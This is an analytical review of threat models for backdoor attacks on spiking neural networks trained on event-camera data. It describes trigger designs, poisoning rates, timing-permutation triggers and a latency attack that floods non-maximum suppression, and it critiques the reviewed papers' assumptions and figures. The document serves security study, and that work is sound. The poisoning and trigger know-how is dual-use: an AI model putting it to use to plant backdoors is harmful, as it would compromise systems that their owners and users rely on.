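# Threat models for backdoor attacks on spiking neural networks: attacker knowledge, access and goals

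## What is a backdoor in a spiking neural network, and what must a threat model state?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network before its owner puts it to use. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but produces an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed in *BadNets* (2017) that an attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding altered samples to its training data. In a spiking neural network (SNN), units pass on discrete spikes over several time steps instead of continuous values. Research on backdoors in SNNs began with a short conference poster in 2022. Abad, Ersoy and colleagues followed it with a wider set of triggers and the first tests of defences in *Sneaky Spikes* (2023).

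A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the defender has. Without one, a reported success rate is hard to interpret. A 100% rate means something different when the attacker trained the network and wrote the trigger directly into a test file than when the attacker only sold the victim some recordings and must later get a trigger in front of a camera that somebody else owns.

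### The spiking neuron

Most SNNs use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It adds up weighted input spikes in a running total, the membrane potential, which leaks away over time. When the potential passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike of its own, and the potential drops. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, give the update for one time step as:

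U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t−1]θ

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, otherwise 0

U is the membrane potential, X the input, W a learned weight, β the fraction of the potential that carries over from one step to the next, θ the threshold and S the output spike. The last term of the first line is the reset, which subtracts θ from the potential at the step after a spike. For example, a neuron with β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1 might start at a potential of zero and receive input spikes at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5.

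| Step | Input | Left after the leak | Added by the input | Reset | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1.220 | 0 | −1 | 0.220 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.698 | no |

The timing of the inputs matters as well as their number. If three input spikes arrive at steps 1, 3 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the neuron still fires once, but at step 5. The neuron's settings also matter. With the threshold at 0.4 and everything else as in the table, the neuron fires four times instead of once. Someone who can change θ or β can therefore change what a network does without changing its weights. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) base their attack in *BadSNN* on this. They trained a network with a threshold of 1 and found that its accuracy fell sharply when they moved the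 threshold away from that value.

Published versions of the equation differ slightly. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reset the potential to a fixed value after a spike instead of subtracting the threshold, so any surplus above the threshold is lost.

### Event cameras and frames

Much of the research on SNN backdoors uses data from event cameras, also called dynamic vision sensors (DVS). An ordinary camera records the whole picture at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel independently sends a signal, called an event, only when its brightness has changed by more than a set amount, so a still scene produces almost no events. *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues) uses a camera with 128 × 128 pixels that typically sends about 100,000 events a second.

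An event consists of the pixel's position (x, y), the time t, and the polarity p, which is ON if the pixel's brightness rose and OFF if it fell.

Researchers usually group these events into a small number of frames before training. *BIDL*, a paper on a software framework for such data, describes the procedure. A window slides along the recording, and the software places each event in the window on one of two grids, one per polarity, leaving every other position at zero. T windows produce T frames with two channels each. Abad and colleagues use T = 16, while Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, mostly use T = 10.

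This preparation limits how an attacker can hide a trigger. In the frames that Abad and colleagues use, a pixel can take only four states (no event, a rise, a fall, or both), compared with 256 levels per colour channel in an ordinary image, so an attacker cannot blend a trigger in by shading it softly. However, the attacker can also hide a trigger by moving or changing it from frame to frame. The timing is coarse, because if software cuts a six-second gesture into 16 equal frames, each frame covers more than a third of a second and the order of events inside it is lost. The access an attacker needs depends on where they intervene, since editing finished frames requires access to the victim's software but moving an object in front of the lens does not.

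### Three ways to obtain a spiking network

Engineers train a conventional network by computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. This calculation needs a useful slope, which a spike lacks because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Surrogate gradients get around this problem, and *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) presents them as a flexible and efficient method. The network fires ordinary spikes when it processes an input, but the training software substitutes the slope of a smooth function when it works backwards to adjust the weights.

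Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a learning rule taken from biology. It strengthens the connection from neuron A to neuron B if A fires just before B, and weakens it if B fires first. The third route is to train a conventional network and convert it into a spiking one. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) note in *Flashy Backdoor* that conversion usually requires long simulations for deep networks and makes the finished network slower to produce an output.

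The training route affects what an attacker can do. Li and colleagues, who proposed the detection method, think that backdoors carry over so easily from conventional networks because surrogate gradients make the training of both kinds so similar. Their experiments use surrogate gradients, as do those in *Sneaky Spikes* and *T-Backdoor*, so the evidence is about networks trained that way. STDP in its basic form uses no labels, so an attacker could not simply attach false ones. With conversion, whoever trained the original conventional network could also have planted a backdoor before it was converted.

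### What the attacker adds to training

Training searches for the weights that make a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. Abad and colleagues describe a backdoor as a second term in that loss. Writing f for the network, w for its weights and L for the loss on one sample, the attacker wants the weights that minimise:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x̂ⱼ; w), ŷ)

The first sum runs over n clean samples x with their correct labels y. The second runs over m samples x̂ that contain the trigger, all with the target label ŷ. A network that does well on both sums has learned both its proper task and the attacker's.

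An attacker who only supplies data can produce the second sum by adding samples, which the victim then trains on as usual. An attacker who runs the training can also set the balance between the two tasks directly, which a supplier of data cannot do. In one of their attacks, Abad and colleagues do this by multiplying the first sum by a factor α and the second by 1 − α.

The formula describes a dirty-label attack, in which the triggered samples are mislabeled, rather than a clean-label attack, in which their labels stay correct. *BadSNN* differs even more from the formula because its training samples contain no trigger. The attacker passes some samples of the target class through the network twice, once with normal neuron settings and once with malicious ones, and finds a suitable trigger after training.

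Papers calculate the share of poisoned data in different ways. If 100 of 1,000 training samples carry a trigger, Li and colleagues' defence paper divides by the total, which gives a poisoning rate of 10%. Abad and colleagues divide the number of triggered samples by the number of clean ones, which gives 11.1%. The gap is small at these values, but *BadSNN* uses the same term for a different quantity, the share of samples used for training under malicious neuron settings.

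The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because a network that performs badly on clean inputs would not be deployed.

Abad and colleagues measure ASR on a test set in which every sample carries the trigger. If that set includes samples that already belong to the target class, then with ten equally common classes a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10%. Abad and colleagues also report the loss of clean accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a fall from 68.3% to 64.9% would appear as 5% rather than 3.4 percentage points.

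A backdoor requires tampering before deployment, whereas an adversarial example is a change to an input that exploits a weakness already present in an untouched network. Riaño and colleagues list earlier studies that fooled SNNs with adversarial examples, including one on a network running on a neuromorphic chip, a processor designed for spiking computation. The two kinds of attack can overlap in practice. *BadSNN* builds its trigger by running a standard algorithm for adversarial examples against the finished network, so some of the trigger's effect might not depend on the backdoor. Testing the same triggers on a clean network of the same design would show how much of their success occurs without the backdoor.

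### The parts of a threat model

A complete threat model first states the attacker's goal, including which inputs the network should get wrong, what outputs it should produce for them, and how hard the attack must be to detect. Li and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who wants the network to assign every triggered input to one class while staying accurate on clean inputs, using a trigger that changes the input as little as possible.

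A threat model must also state what the attacker knows about the training data, the network's architecture, its weights and the defence that the victim will use. An attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it is called an adaptive attacker. Tests that don't include an adaptive attacker are easier for a defence to pass.

The attacker's access before deployment is separate from their knowledge, because they may know something without being able to change it. The attacker may be able to alter the training data, the training procedure or the neuron settings. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared network without sharing their data, the attacker may control some of the devices' updates. The attacker may also have access to the chip that runs the network. Different attackers have different combinations of access. A company hired to train the network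 normally controls the data, the procedure and the neuron settings, while someone who publishes a dataset controls only the data.

An experiment can require more access than its stated attack scenario implies. In *Sneaky Spikes*, a second network generates a different dynamic trigger for each sample, and the attacker trains this network together with the victim's. A hired trainer would have the access to do this. A data supplier could attempt something similar only by guessing the victim's architecture and training a copy, and the attack might then work less well.

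Test-time access is the attacker's ability to put the trigger into an input once the network is in use. Access before deployment doesn't guarantee it, so a threat model must state the two separately. *T-Backdoor* uses triggers that alter the timing of a recording, for example by delaying or swapping frames, and states that the attacker could be a dataset provider with no direct access to the model. Such a provider may well be able to plant the backdoor, but using it also requires a way to delay or reorder the victim's data after deployment, which supplying a dataset doesn't provide. *T-Backdoor* suggests that the sensor or a preprocessing step could introduce the delay, which would require a second intrusion or an accomplice. In its experiments, which are entirely digital, the researchers edit the test files themselves.

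Finally, a threat model must state what the defender knows and has access to. Li and colleagues are unusually explicit about this in their defence paper. Their defender can read the network's weights and internal activity (white-box access), but has no training data, no clean network to compare against, and no idea whether an attack took place. This defender must detect a backdoor without any data, and has only a small set of unlabelled samples for removing one. The client in *Sneaky Spikes* has much more to work with, because it supplied the training data and kept a separate test set. Testing on that set alone will not expose the backdoor, since it contains no triggers and the attack leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged. But the client could run defences that Li and colleagues' defender could not.

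| Threat model | Attacker's position | Access before deployment | Access at test time | What the defender holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | Company that trains the network for a client | Data, training and model | Digital triggers only | Original dataset, separate test set, finished model |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Provider of a finished model | Data, labels and training | A trigger in the input; no route given | Finished model; a few unlabelled samples for removal only |
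| *BadSNN* | Trainer with full control | Training, weights and neuron settings | An optimised change to the input; no route given | Not specified |
| *T-Backdoor* | Dataset provider, hired trainer or model publisher | Data, and in some versions the model | Digital triggers only | Not specified |

All four describe how the attacker gets access to training in more detail than how the attacker gets access to the input. This is a weakness because a hired trainer who returns the finished model may never have access to the client's camera or computers again.

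### The datasets

Four datasets recur across this research.

| Dataset | Content | Recordings | Pixels | Source of the events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | 34 × 34 | Still images on a monitor, with a moving sensor |
| N-Caltech101 | Objects, 100 classes plus background | 8,709 | Up to 240 × 180 | Still images on a monitor, with a moving sensor |
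| CIFAR10-DVS | Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 10,000 | 128 × 128 | Images moving on a monitor, with a fixed camera |
| DVS128-Gesture | Hand and arm gestures, 11 classes | 1,342 | 128 × 128 | Live people |

Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, made the first two datasets. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so they mounted the sensor on motors and tilted it through three small movements in front of each still image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CIFAR10-DVS*, kept the camera still and moved the images on a screen. Only DVS128-Gesture shows live scenes. Amir and colleagues recorded 29 people under three kinds of lighting and reserved the recordings of six people for testing.

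Published sample counts don't always agree. Abad and colleagues give N-Caltech101 8,709 training samples and 823 test samples, but Orchard and colleagues give 8,709 as the size of the whole dataset. For DVS128-Gesture, Abad and colleagues count 1,176 training samples and 288 test samples, a total of 1,464, not 1,342. With 288 test samples, each one changes the score by about a third of a percentage point.

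The difficulty of the normal task also affects how a result should be interpreted. In *Sneaky Spikes*, the clean networks reach 99.4% accuracy on N-MNIST and 92.5% on DVS128-Gesture, but only 75.5% on N-Caltech101 and 68.3% on CIFAR10-DVS. The clean CIFAR10-DVS network therefore misclassifies nearly a third of its inputs even without an attack.

Recordings of a screen do not represent a street or a hospital ward well. The monitor's refresh left a 60 Hz signal in CIFAR10-DVS, and the dataset's makers removed it by adjusting the timestamps. *Low-Power Dynamic Object Detection and Classification With Freely Moving Event Cameras* reports that N-MNIST and N-Caltech101 do not generalise well to real-world scenes because the camera made only limited, predefined movements. *Is Neuromorphic MNIST Neuromorphic?* describes how every N-MNIST recording follows the same movements on the same schedule.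 This regularity probably makes a trigger based on timing easier to learn than it would be in recordings of people who move at their own pace.

Researchers still use the older datasets. For example, *SE-SNN*, a May 2026 paper on a new network design, tests on CIFAR10-DVS. Using a live dataset does not make an attack physical. If researchers paste a square into a recording of a real person waving, the attacker in their experiment still needs write access to the data.

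### Where spiking networks are in use

SNNs are attractive where power is limited. Eshraghian and colleagues list work on nerve implants, drones, robots and audio processing, and say that the first commercial products are often meant for devices that process data close to where they record it. Amir and colleagues ran a complete gesture recogniser on IBM's TrueNorth chip, with input directly from a live event camera, using less than 200 milliwatts.

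Recent examples look similar. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) describes a gesture classifier on a newer research chip. To fit the chip's memory, the classifier's developers shrank the recordings from 128 × 128 to 32 × 32 pixels, which merges each block of 16 pixels into one. A small trigger designed at full resolution might not survive this merging. *Helios 2.0* (2025) presents a low-power gesture recogniser for wearable devices with event sensors, though an event sensor can feed a conventional network just as well.

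These are signs of active development, but they fall well short of showing that SNNs are widely used in critical systems. *BadSNN* states that SNNs are increasingly deployed in autonomous driving, medical devices and surveillance, but gives no source. The review of earlier work in *T-Backdoor*, from September 2026, covers only research attacks and mentions no backdoor in a deployed SNN. Such attacks may still have occurred, because a review of research papers does not track incidents and the victim of a backdoor that works as intended has little reason to report anything.

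## What does the attacker want the network to do?

In most backdoor attacks on SNNs, the attacker wants the classifier to assign every input containing the trigger to one class. Li and colleagues call this an all-to-one attack, while Miah and colleagues call it one-to-one in *T-Backdoor*. An attacker may also want to affect only certain classes, choose between several wrong outputs, or slow the system down while leaving its answers almost unchanged.

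### Wrong answers

An all-to-one backdoor is the easiest for a network to learn, because the network only has to recognise the trigger. A source-specific attack sends only chosen classes to the target, so the network must recognise both the trigger and the class. To teach it this, the attacker adds the trigger to samples from the chosen classes and gives them the target label, then adds the same trigger to samples from other classes and keeps their correct labels.

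Miah and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10-DVS with three source classes. The ASR was between 79% and 84%, depending on the trigger, compared with nearly 100% for their all-to-one attacks on the same dataset. The trigger also worked on 27% to 41% of inputs from classes it wasn't meant to affect. Clean accuracy was 67% to 68% overall, not far below the clean network's 71%, but only 50% to 54% on the three source classes. Miah and colleagues don't give the clean network's accuracy on those classes, so some of that gap may not be due to the attack. Still, a user who checks accuracy class by class is more likely to notice this attack than one who checks only the average.

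With several triggers, an attacker can choose at test time which wrong answer the network gives. *T-Backdoor* links, for example, a one-frame delay to one class and a two-frame delay to another. Its success varies by trigger and dataset. The attacker also needs finer control over the input, because a delay of the wrong length produces the wrong target class.

### Wasted time

All of these attacks damage the integrity of the network's output. An availability attack instead makes the system run slowly or use more resources. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026) planted an availability backdoor in SpikeYOLO, a spiking network that detects objects in event-camera recordings of traffic.

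An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the most confident box left. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 8 × 8 boxes, one shifted two pixels sideways from the other, share 48 pixels and cover 80, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS would delete the less confident one.

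In the worst case, non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares every pair of boxes, which is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. A hundred candidates need at most 4,950 comparisons, but 10,000 need up to about 50 million. An attacker who makes the detector propose thousands of false objects therefore adds many comparisons, and NMS then removes most of the false boxes that would reveal the attack.

Earlier attacks did this to conventional detectors. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) added a pattern to the input of an unmodified detector, and *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes planting a backdoor by manipulating training. Baek and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only the training data. This attacker randomly picks 5% to 20% of the training frames, inserts the trigger, keeps the correct boxes and adds many overlapping fake ones on the background nearby. The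 victim then trains the detector as usual.

They tested three triggers: a small patch of events with a single polarity, a weighted patch that imitates the events of real objects, and sparse noise across the whole frame for two consecutive frames. The table shows some of their results on a desktop graphics card. Box density controls how many fake boxes each poisoned frame receives.

| Trigger | Frames poisoned | Box density | mAP@0.5 | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) |
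|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean detector) | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.165 | 42.6 |
| Single-polarity patch | 10% | 1.0 | 0.646 | 2.245 | 45.1 |
| Weighted patch | 10% | 1.0 | 0.651 | 0.902 | 43.6 |
| Noise | 10% | 0.5 | 0.645 | 1.935 | 44.5 |
| Noise | 10% | 1.0 | 0.580 | 2.872 | 44.1 |
| Noise | 20% | 1.0 | 0.567 | 6.660 | 49.5 |

In the strongest setting, NMS took about 40 times as long as on the clean detector. Baek and colleagues report an increase of up to 38×. NMS time grew almost with the square of the number of candidates. Between the weakest and strongest noise settings in the table, candidates rose 1.9-fold, from 5,417 to 10,495, and NMS time rose 3.4-fold.

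The effect on the whole system was much smaller, because NMS took up only 0.4% of the clean detector's time. Total time rose from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds, or 16%. Baek and colleagues report 21.9%, but all their percentages for the noise trigger imply a clean time of about 40.6 milliseconds, not the 42.6 in their table. The slower system would still meet a 50-millisecond deadline but would miss a 45-millisecond one.

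Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, likewise say of such attacks in general that whether extra work in one stage harms the system depends on that stage's share of the total time, the slack before the deadline and any existing limits on the work. They describe an independent evaluation of four NMS attacks on conventional detectors, which found that an attacker could not produce enough candidates to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when NMS runs on a graphics processor. A slower processor makes such a limit easier to exceed, so Baek and colleagues also ran their attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. NMS took 3.87 times as long there, and the lowest level of processor use between peaks rose from 53% to 75%, leaving less capacity for other tasks. They report no missed deadlines.

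The attacker in this scenario needs to know something about the detector. SpikeYOLO detects small, medium and large objects at separate levels, and the attack works well only if the fake boxes match one of these levels. Boxes of 8 × 8 pixels raised NMS time to 2.78 milliseconds, but boxes of 2 × 2 raised it to only 0.53. Large fake boxes reduced accuracy more, and mAP@0.5 fell to 0.294 with boxes of 40 × 40.

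As with *T-Backdoor*, supplying the training data does not give the attacker a way to deliver the trigger. Baek and colleagues say their attacker cannot change the deployment environment, yet they themselves add the noise to the test frames.

A related kind of attack wastes energy without causing delay. Spiking hardware saves power when few neurons fire, so an input that causes more spikes drains the battery faster. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) treats a noticeable delay as a failure because it would alert the user. Its attack changes the inputs to an unmodified network, so it needs no backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a backdoor with the same aim, but on conventional networks.

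### What a held-out test set reveals

All of these goals depend on the network performing almost normally on clean inputs. For detectors, the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false detections. In mAP@0.5, a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the real object's box is at least 0.5.

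Baek and colleagues describe accuracy as largely preserved, with a fall of less than 0.099. Their table shows a fall of exactly 0.099, from 0.666 to 0.567, in the same setting as the 40-fold increase in NMS time. This is 15% of the original score. *Integer-Valued Training and Spike-Driven Inference Spiking Neural Network* (2024), which introduced SpikeYOLO, reports 67.2% on the same dataset, compared with 59.0% for the best earlier spiking detector. The backdoor therefore lowers accuracy by more than SpikeYOLO had raised it, and anyone who knew the published score would probably suspect a problem. The milder attacks are harder to notice. The single-polarity patch lowers accuracy by only 0.020 and still makes NMS nearly 14 times slower.

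It is also unclear which frames the loss in mAP was measured on. Baek and colleagues define mAP as a check on clean inputs, but they attribute its small fall to NMS deleting false candidates, and those should appear mainly on triggered inputs. If they measured mAP on triggered frames, the loss on clean frames might be smaller or zero.

Users can notice a drop in accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect. For a public benchmark, they can use the published results, but a company with its own recordings may have nothing to compare with. The client in *Sneaky Spikes* outsourced the training because it lacked the computers, so it is unlikely to have a clean network for comparison.

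Small test sets make small losses even harder to detect. Abad and colleagues found that, on the harder datasets, static triggers reduced accuracy by up to about 5% of its original value in most cases, and moving triggers by up to 7%. On DVS128-Gesture, a 5% loss would lower a network's accuracy from 92.5% to 87.9%, which is about 13 more errors on 288 test samples. The standard error of a 92.5% score on that many samples is about 1.6 percentage points, so a user might notice a loss of 4.6 points but could easily attribute a loss of one or two to chance. N-MNIST has 10,000 test samples, enough to reveal much smaller losses, but the static and moving triggers caused no loss on that dataset.

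A test that records only accuracy might miss an availability attack even if the test set contained triggers. The user would also have to record the number of candidates or the time each input takes.

### From whom must the trigger be hidden?

Researchers often measure how well an attacker has hidden a trigger by comparing the triggered input with the clean original. Structural similarity (SSIM) makes this comparison over small windows of an image instead of single pixels. For a clean window x and its triggered version x̂, it is:

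SSIM(x, x̂) = (2μₓμₓ̂ + c₁)(2σₓₓ̂ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μₓ̂² + c₁)(σₓ² + σₓ̂² + c₂))

Here μ is the average pixel value in a window, σ² the variance, σₓₓ̂ the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1, or 100%. Abad and colleagues compared each frame with its triggered version and averaged the scores over the frames of 16 randomly chosen test samples.

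They also showed 25 participants sets of four images from DVS128-Gesture, three clean and one with a trigger, and asked them to pick out the altered one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Trigger | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Static (a square in a fixed place) | 50.6% on average |
| Moving (a square that shifts from frame to frame) | 73.3% on average |
| Smart (place and polarity chosen from the activity in the data) | 84% on average |
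| Dynamic (a different pattern for each sample), budget 0.01 | 4% |
| Dynamic, budget 0.1 | 96% |

The budget is the maximum amount the dynamic trigger may change any single value in a frame. For the other triggers, the averages combine settings with very different results, and participants failed to find triggers in the busiest part of the image. Abad and colleagues designed the moving trigger to be harder to spot than the static one, but on average more people found it. The smart trigger's 84% has little practical meaning for DVS128-Gesture, because the smart attack did not work on that dataset.

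Only one of the 25 participants (4%) picked the right image, but about six should have done so by luck if the trigger had been invisible. The probability of one or none is below 1%, so something probably drew people towards the clean images. The result supports the claim that the trigger was hard to see, but 4% shouldn't be taken as a detection rate. A change of 0.01 is much smaller than a single event, so no event camera could record it, and the attacker would have to write it into the finished frames.

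SSIM did not separate visible from invisible triggers well. Static and moving triggers scored up to 98.5% and dynamic ones up to 99.9%, yet in Abad and colleagues' examples a static square is obvious, while they could not tell a dynamic trigger from the clean image. Averaging probably explains much of this. A square of 13 × 13 pixels covers about 1% of a 128 × 128 frame, so even if similarity fell to zero inside the square and stayed perfect elsewhere, the average would still be about 99%, whereas a person looks straight at the square. SSIM also compares frames one at a time, so it does not measure how odd a motionless block looks in a recording where everything else moves.

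Real inspectors would have a harder task than the participants, who knew that one image in four was altered and could compare it with the others. Inspectors would also need a reason to check. The client in *Sneaky Spikes* never sees the poisoned samples, so their appearance doesn't matter to the client.

Someone who inspects a dataset before buying it can see the labels as well as the recordings. In a dirty-label attack, a recording of clapping labelled as waving is suspicious even if the trigger is invisible. Likewise, anyone who displayed the poisoned frames in *Event Burst Trigger* with their bounding boxes would see clusters of boxes around nothing. Baek and colleagues did not test whether people notice these clusters, though they did test STRIP, an automatic check for triggered inputs.

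After deployment, there may be no human viewing the data. A gesture recogniser, for example, can pass events straight from the sensor to the chip without producing a picture. If the attacker uses a physical trigger such as a flashing light, only people in the room might notice it, and they see the light itself, which can be far more conspicuous than its trace in the event data.

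## What can an attacker do by tampering only with the training data?

A dataset provider has less access than any other attacker in the training pipeline. The provider alters some recordings, usually along with their labels, and hands over the dataset. The victim then chooses the architecture, sets the neurons' thresholds and runs the training. *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek et al.) and *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad et al.) both assume this attacker. *Flashy Backdoor* uses a physical trigger.

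The provider can still train their own networks on the data and keep the trigger that works best, though that trigger may work less well if the victim uses a different architecture or divides each recording into a different number of frames.

### Static, moving and smart triggers

Abad and colleagues give their attacker full access to the model, but three of their four triggers require only the data. Each of these three is a square that the attacker writes into the finished frames. Every pixel in the square takes one of four states, numbered p0 to p3. Because p0 means no event, a p0 square erases any events underneath it.

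The moving square shifts two pixels sideways between consecutive frames, so it has moved 30 pixels by the last of the 16 frames. That is almost the full width of an N-MNIST recording but less than a quarter of the width of a DVS128-Gesture recording.

The attacker needs only the recordings to design the smart trigger. They divide the frame into nine regions, count the polarity changes in each region over all frames of the samples to be poisoned, and pick the region with the most changes. The trigger is a square that has the polarity least common in that region and moves around within it.

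For the static and moving triggers, Abad and colleagues tried five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, two sizes (1% and 10% of the input), three positions and four polarities, which makes 120 combinations per dataset for each trigger. They don't state whether size refers to the square's side or its area. Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*, modelled their event-data triggers on these and describe a 12 × 12 square on a 128 × 128 frame as about 10%, so they measure size by side length. If Abad and colleagues did the same, a 1% trigger on a frame of that size is about one pixel wide.

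A static trigger with a size of 1% worked reliably only on N-MNIST. The harder datasets, CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128-Gesture, needed a size of 10%. A 10% square static trigger with a 10% poisoning rate reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR10-DVS in every position and polarity.

Position and polarity interact because the square has to contrast with its surroundings. On N-MNIST, a p0 square in an empty corner changes nothing, so the network has no trigger to learn. In the middle, the square cuts a hole in the digit, and even the 1% version reached up to 100% attack success. CIFAR10-DVS was the only dataset on which a static p0 square reached 100% in the bottom-right corner, which Abad and colleagues attribute to the dataset's noisy background.

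Moving the trigger helps when it lies over the main action, because the square then doesn't cover the same part of the scene throughout the recording. On DVS128-Gesture, moving triggers that started in the middle reached 100% attack success with two of the four polarities. Moving squares with polarity p0 in the bottom-right corner failed on the harder datasets.

To test one defence, Abad and colleagues chose settings that scored well on both the normal task and the attack. The table shows the results before they applied the defence.

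| Dataset | Clean network's accuracy | Static: clean accuracy | Static: ASR | Moving: clean accuracy | Moving: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 68.3% | 67.7% | 100% | 68.2% | 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture | 92.5% | 92.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 98.5% |

These are favourable settings, and a dataset provider would have to find them without access to the victim's network. Abad and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so their results don't show whether the best setting for one network also works well on another.

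The smart trigger worked best when it was placed in the busiest region and used the least common polarity. With the most common polarity, it tended to blend into the recording, although the instructions for reproducing the experiments give an expected result of about 100% on N-MNIST with that choice. When the trigger was 1% of the input size, it showed promise only on N-MNIST at the highest poisoning rate.

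The smart trigger failed on DVS128-Gesture. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the small number of samples, which makes the choice of region imprecise. That can't be the whole explanation, because simple moving triggers worked on the same dataset without choosing a region. The smart trigger's less regular path might also make it harder to learn from few examples.

### How many recordings must the attacker alter?

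The table converts each poisoning rate into a number of recordings, which is easier to judge. It applies the rate to the whole training set, using the sizes that Abad and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Training samples | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 60,000 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 9,000 | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| N-Caltech101 | 8,709 | 9 | 87 | 871 |
| DVS128-Gesture | 1,176 | 1 | 12 | 118 |

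The 29 participants in DVS128-Gesture contributed an average of about 46 recordings each. One dishonest participant could therefore supply the 12 recordings needed to poison 1% of the training set, if they could also change the labels. Poisoning 10% would take two or three participants.

The text of *Sneaky Spikes* gives a different count, stating that at a rate of 0.01 only one DVS128-Gesture sample contains the trigger, and uses this to explain why small triggers fail there. But 1% of 1,176 is about 12. One sample would fit a rate of 0.1%, which Abad and colleagues also tested, so they may have confused the two rates. Or they may have meant one sample per class, since 12 samples spread over 11 classes is about one each.

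The difference matters for their most striking result on this dataset, in which a static p0 trigger of 30% in the top-left corner reached 99% at the 0.01 rate. It is plausible that 12 mislabelled recordings could plant a backdoor, but it would be remarkable if one could, and inspecting the data would then be almost hopeless. In a later test against a defence, they also describe a 30% trigger as successful at a rate of 0.001, which would be a single recording, but the text gives no separate figure for it.

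### Triggers made of timing

A square adds events or removes them, so it changes how many events a recording contains. Miah and colleagues tried to avoid this in *T-Backdoor* (September 2026). Their three triggers leave the content of each frame alone and change only which frame appears at which step. If σ(t) is the number of the original frame that appears at step t, then for ten frames numbered 0 to 9:

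Rate: σ(t) = min(⌊r·t⌋, 9)

Latency: σ(t) = 0 if t < d, otherwise t − d

Jitter: swap frames 2ks and 2ks + s for k = 0, …, n − 1, where s = max(1, ⌊10/(2n)⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The attacker chooses the playback speed r, the delay d or the number of swaps n. The table below applies the formulas to an invented recording whose ten frames contain 12, 30, 25, 20, 18, 40, 22, 15, 10 and 8 events.

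| Trigger | Original frames in their new order | Total events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 200 |
| Rate, r = 0.1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 120 |
| Rate, r = 0.5 | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 | 210 |
| Rate, r = 1.2 | 0 1 2 3 4 6 7 8 9 9 | 168 |
| Rate, r = 2.3 | 0 2 4 6 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 125 |
| Latency, d = 1 | 0 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 204 |
| Latency, d = 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 3 4 | 165 |
| Jitter, n = 1 | 5 1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 | 200 |
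| Jitter, n = 5 | 1 0 3 2 5 4 7 6 9 8 | 200 |

Jitter always preserves the total because it reorders the frames without repeating or dropping any. Rate and latency repeat some frames and drop others, so the total stays the same only by coincidence. In the tests on N-MNIST, it changed by only 0.09% for latency and 0.17% for rate.

Jitter preserves the total number of events but can change the number at each step, so someone who compares the recordings step by step could still see the swap. Miah and colleagues report exactly zero for jitter on all three of their measures of change, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their formula for this divergence compares the share of events at each step in the clean recording with the share at the same step in the triggered one. The single swap in the example gives a divergence of about 0.17. A result of exactly zero would require the swapped frames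 to contain equal numbers of events, or a calculation that ignores the order of the frames.

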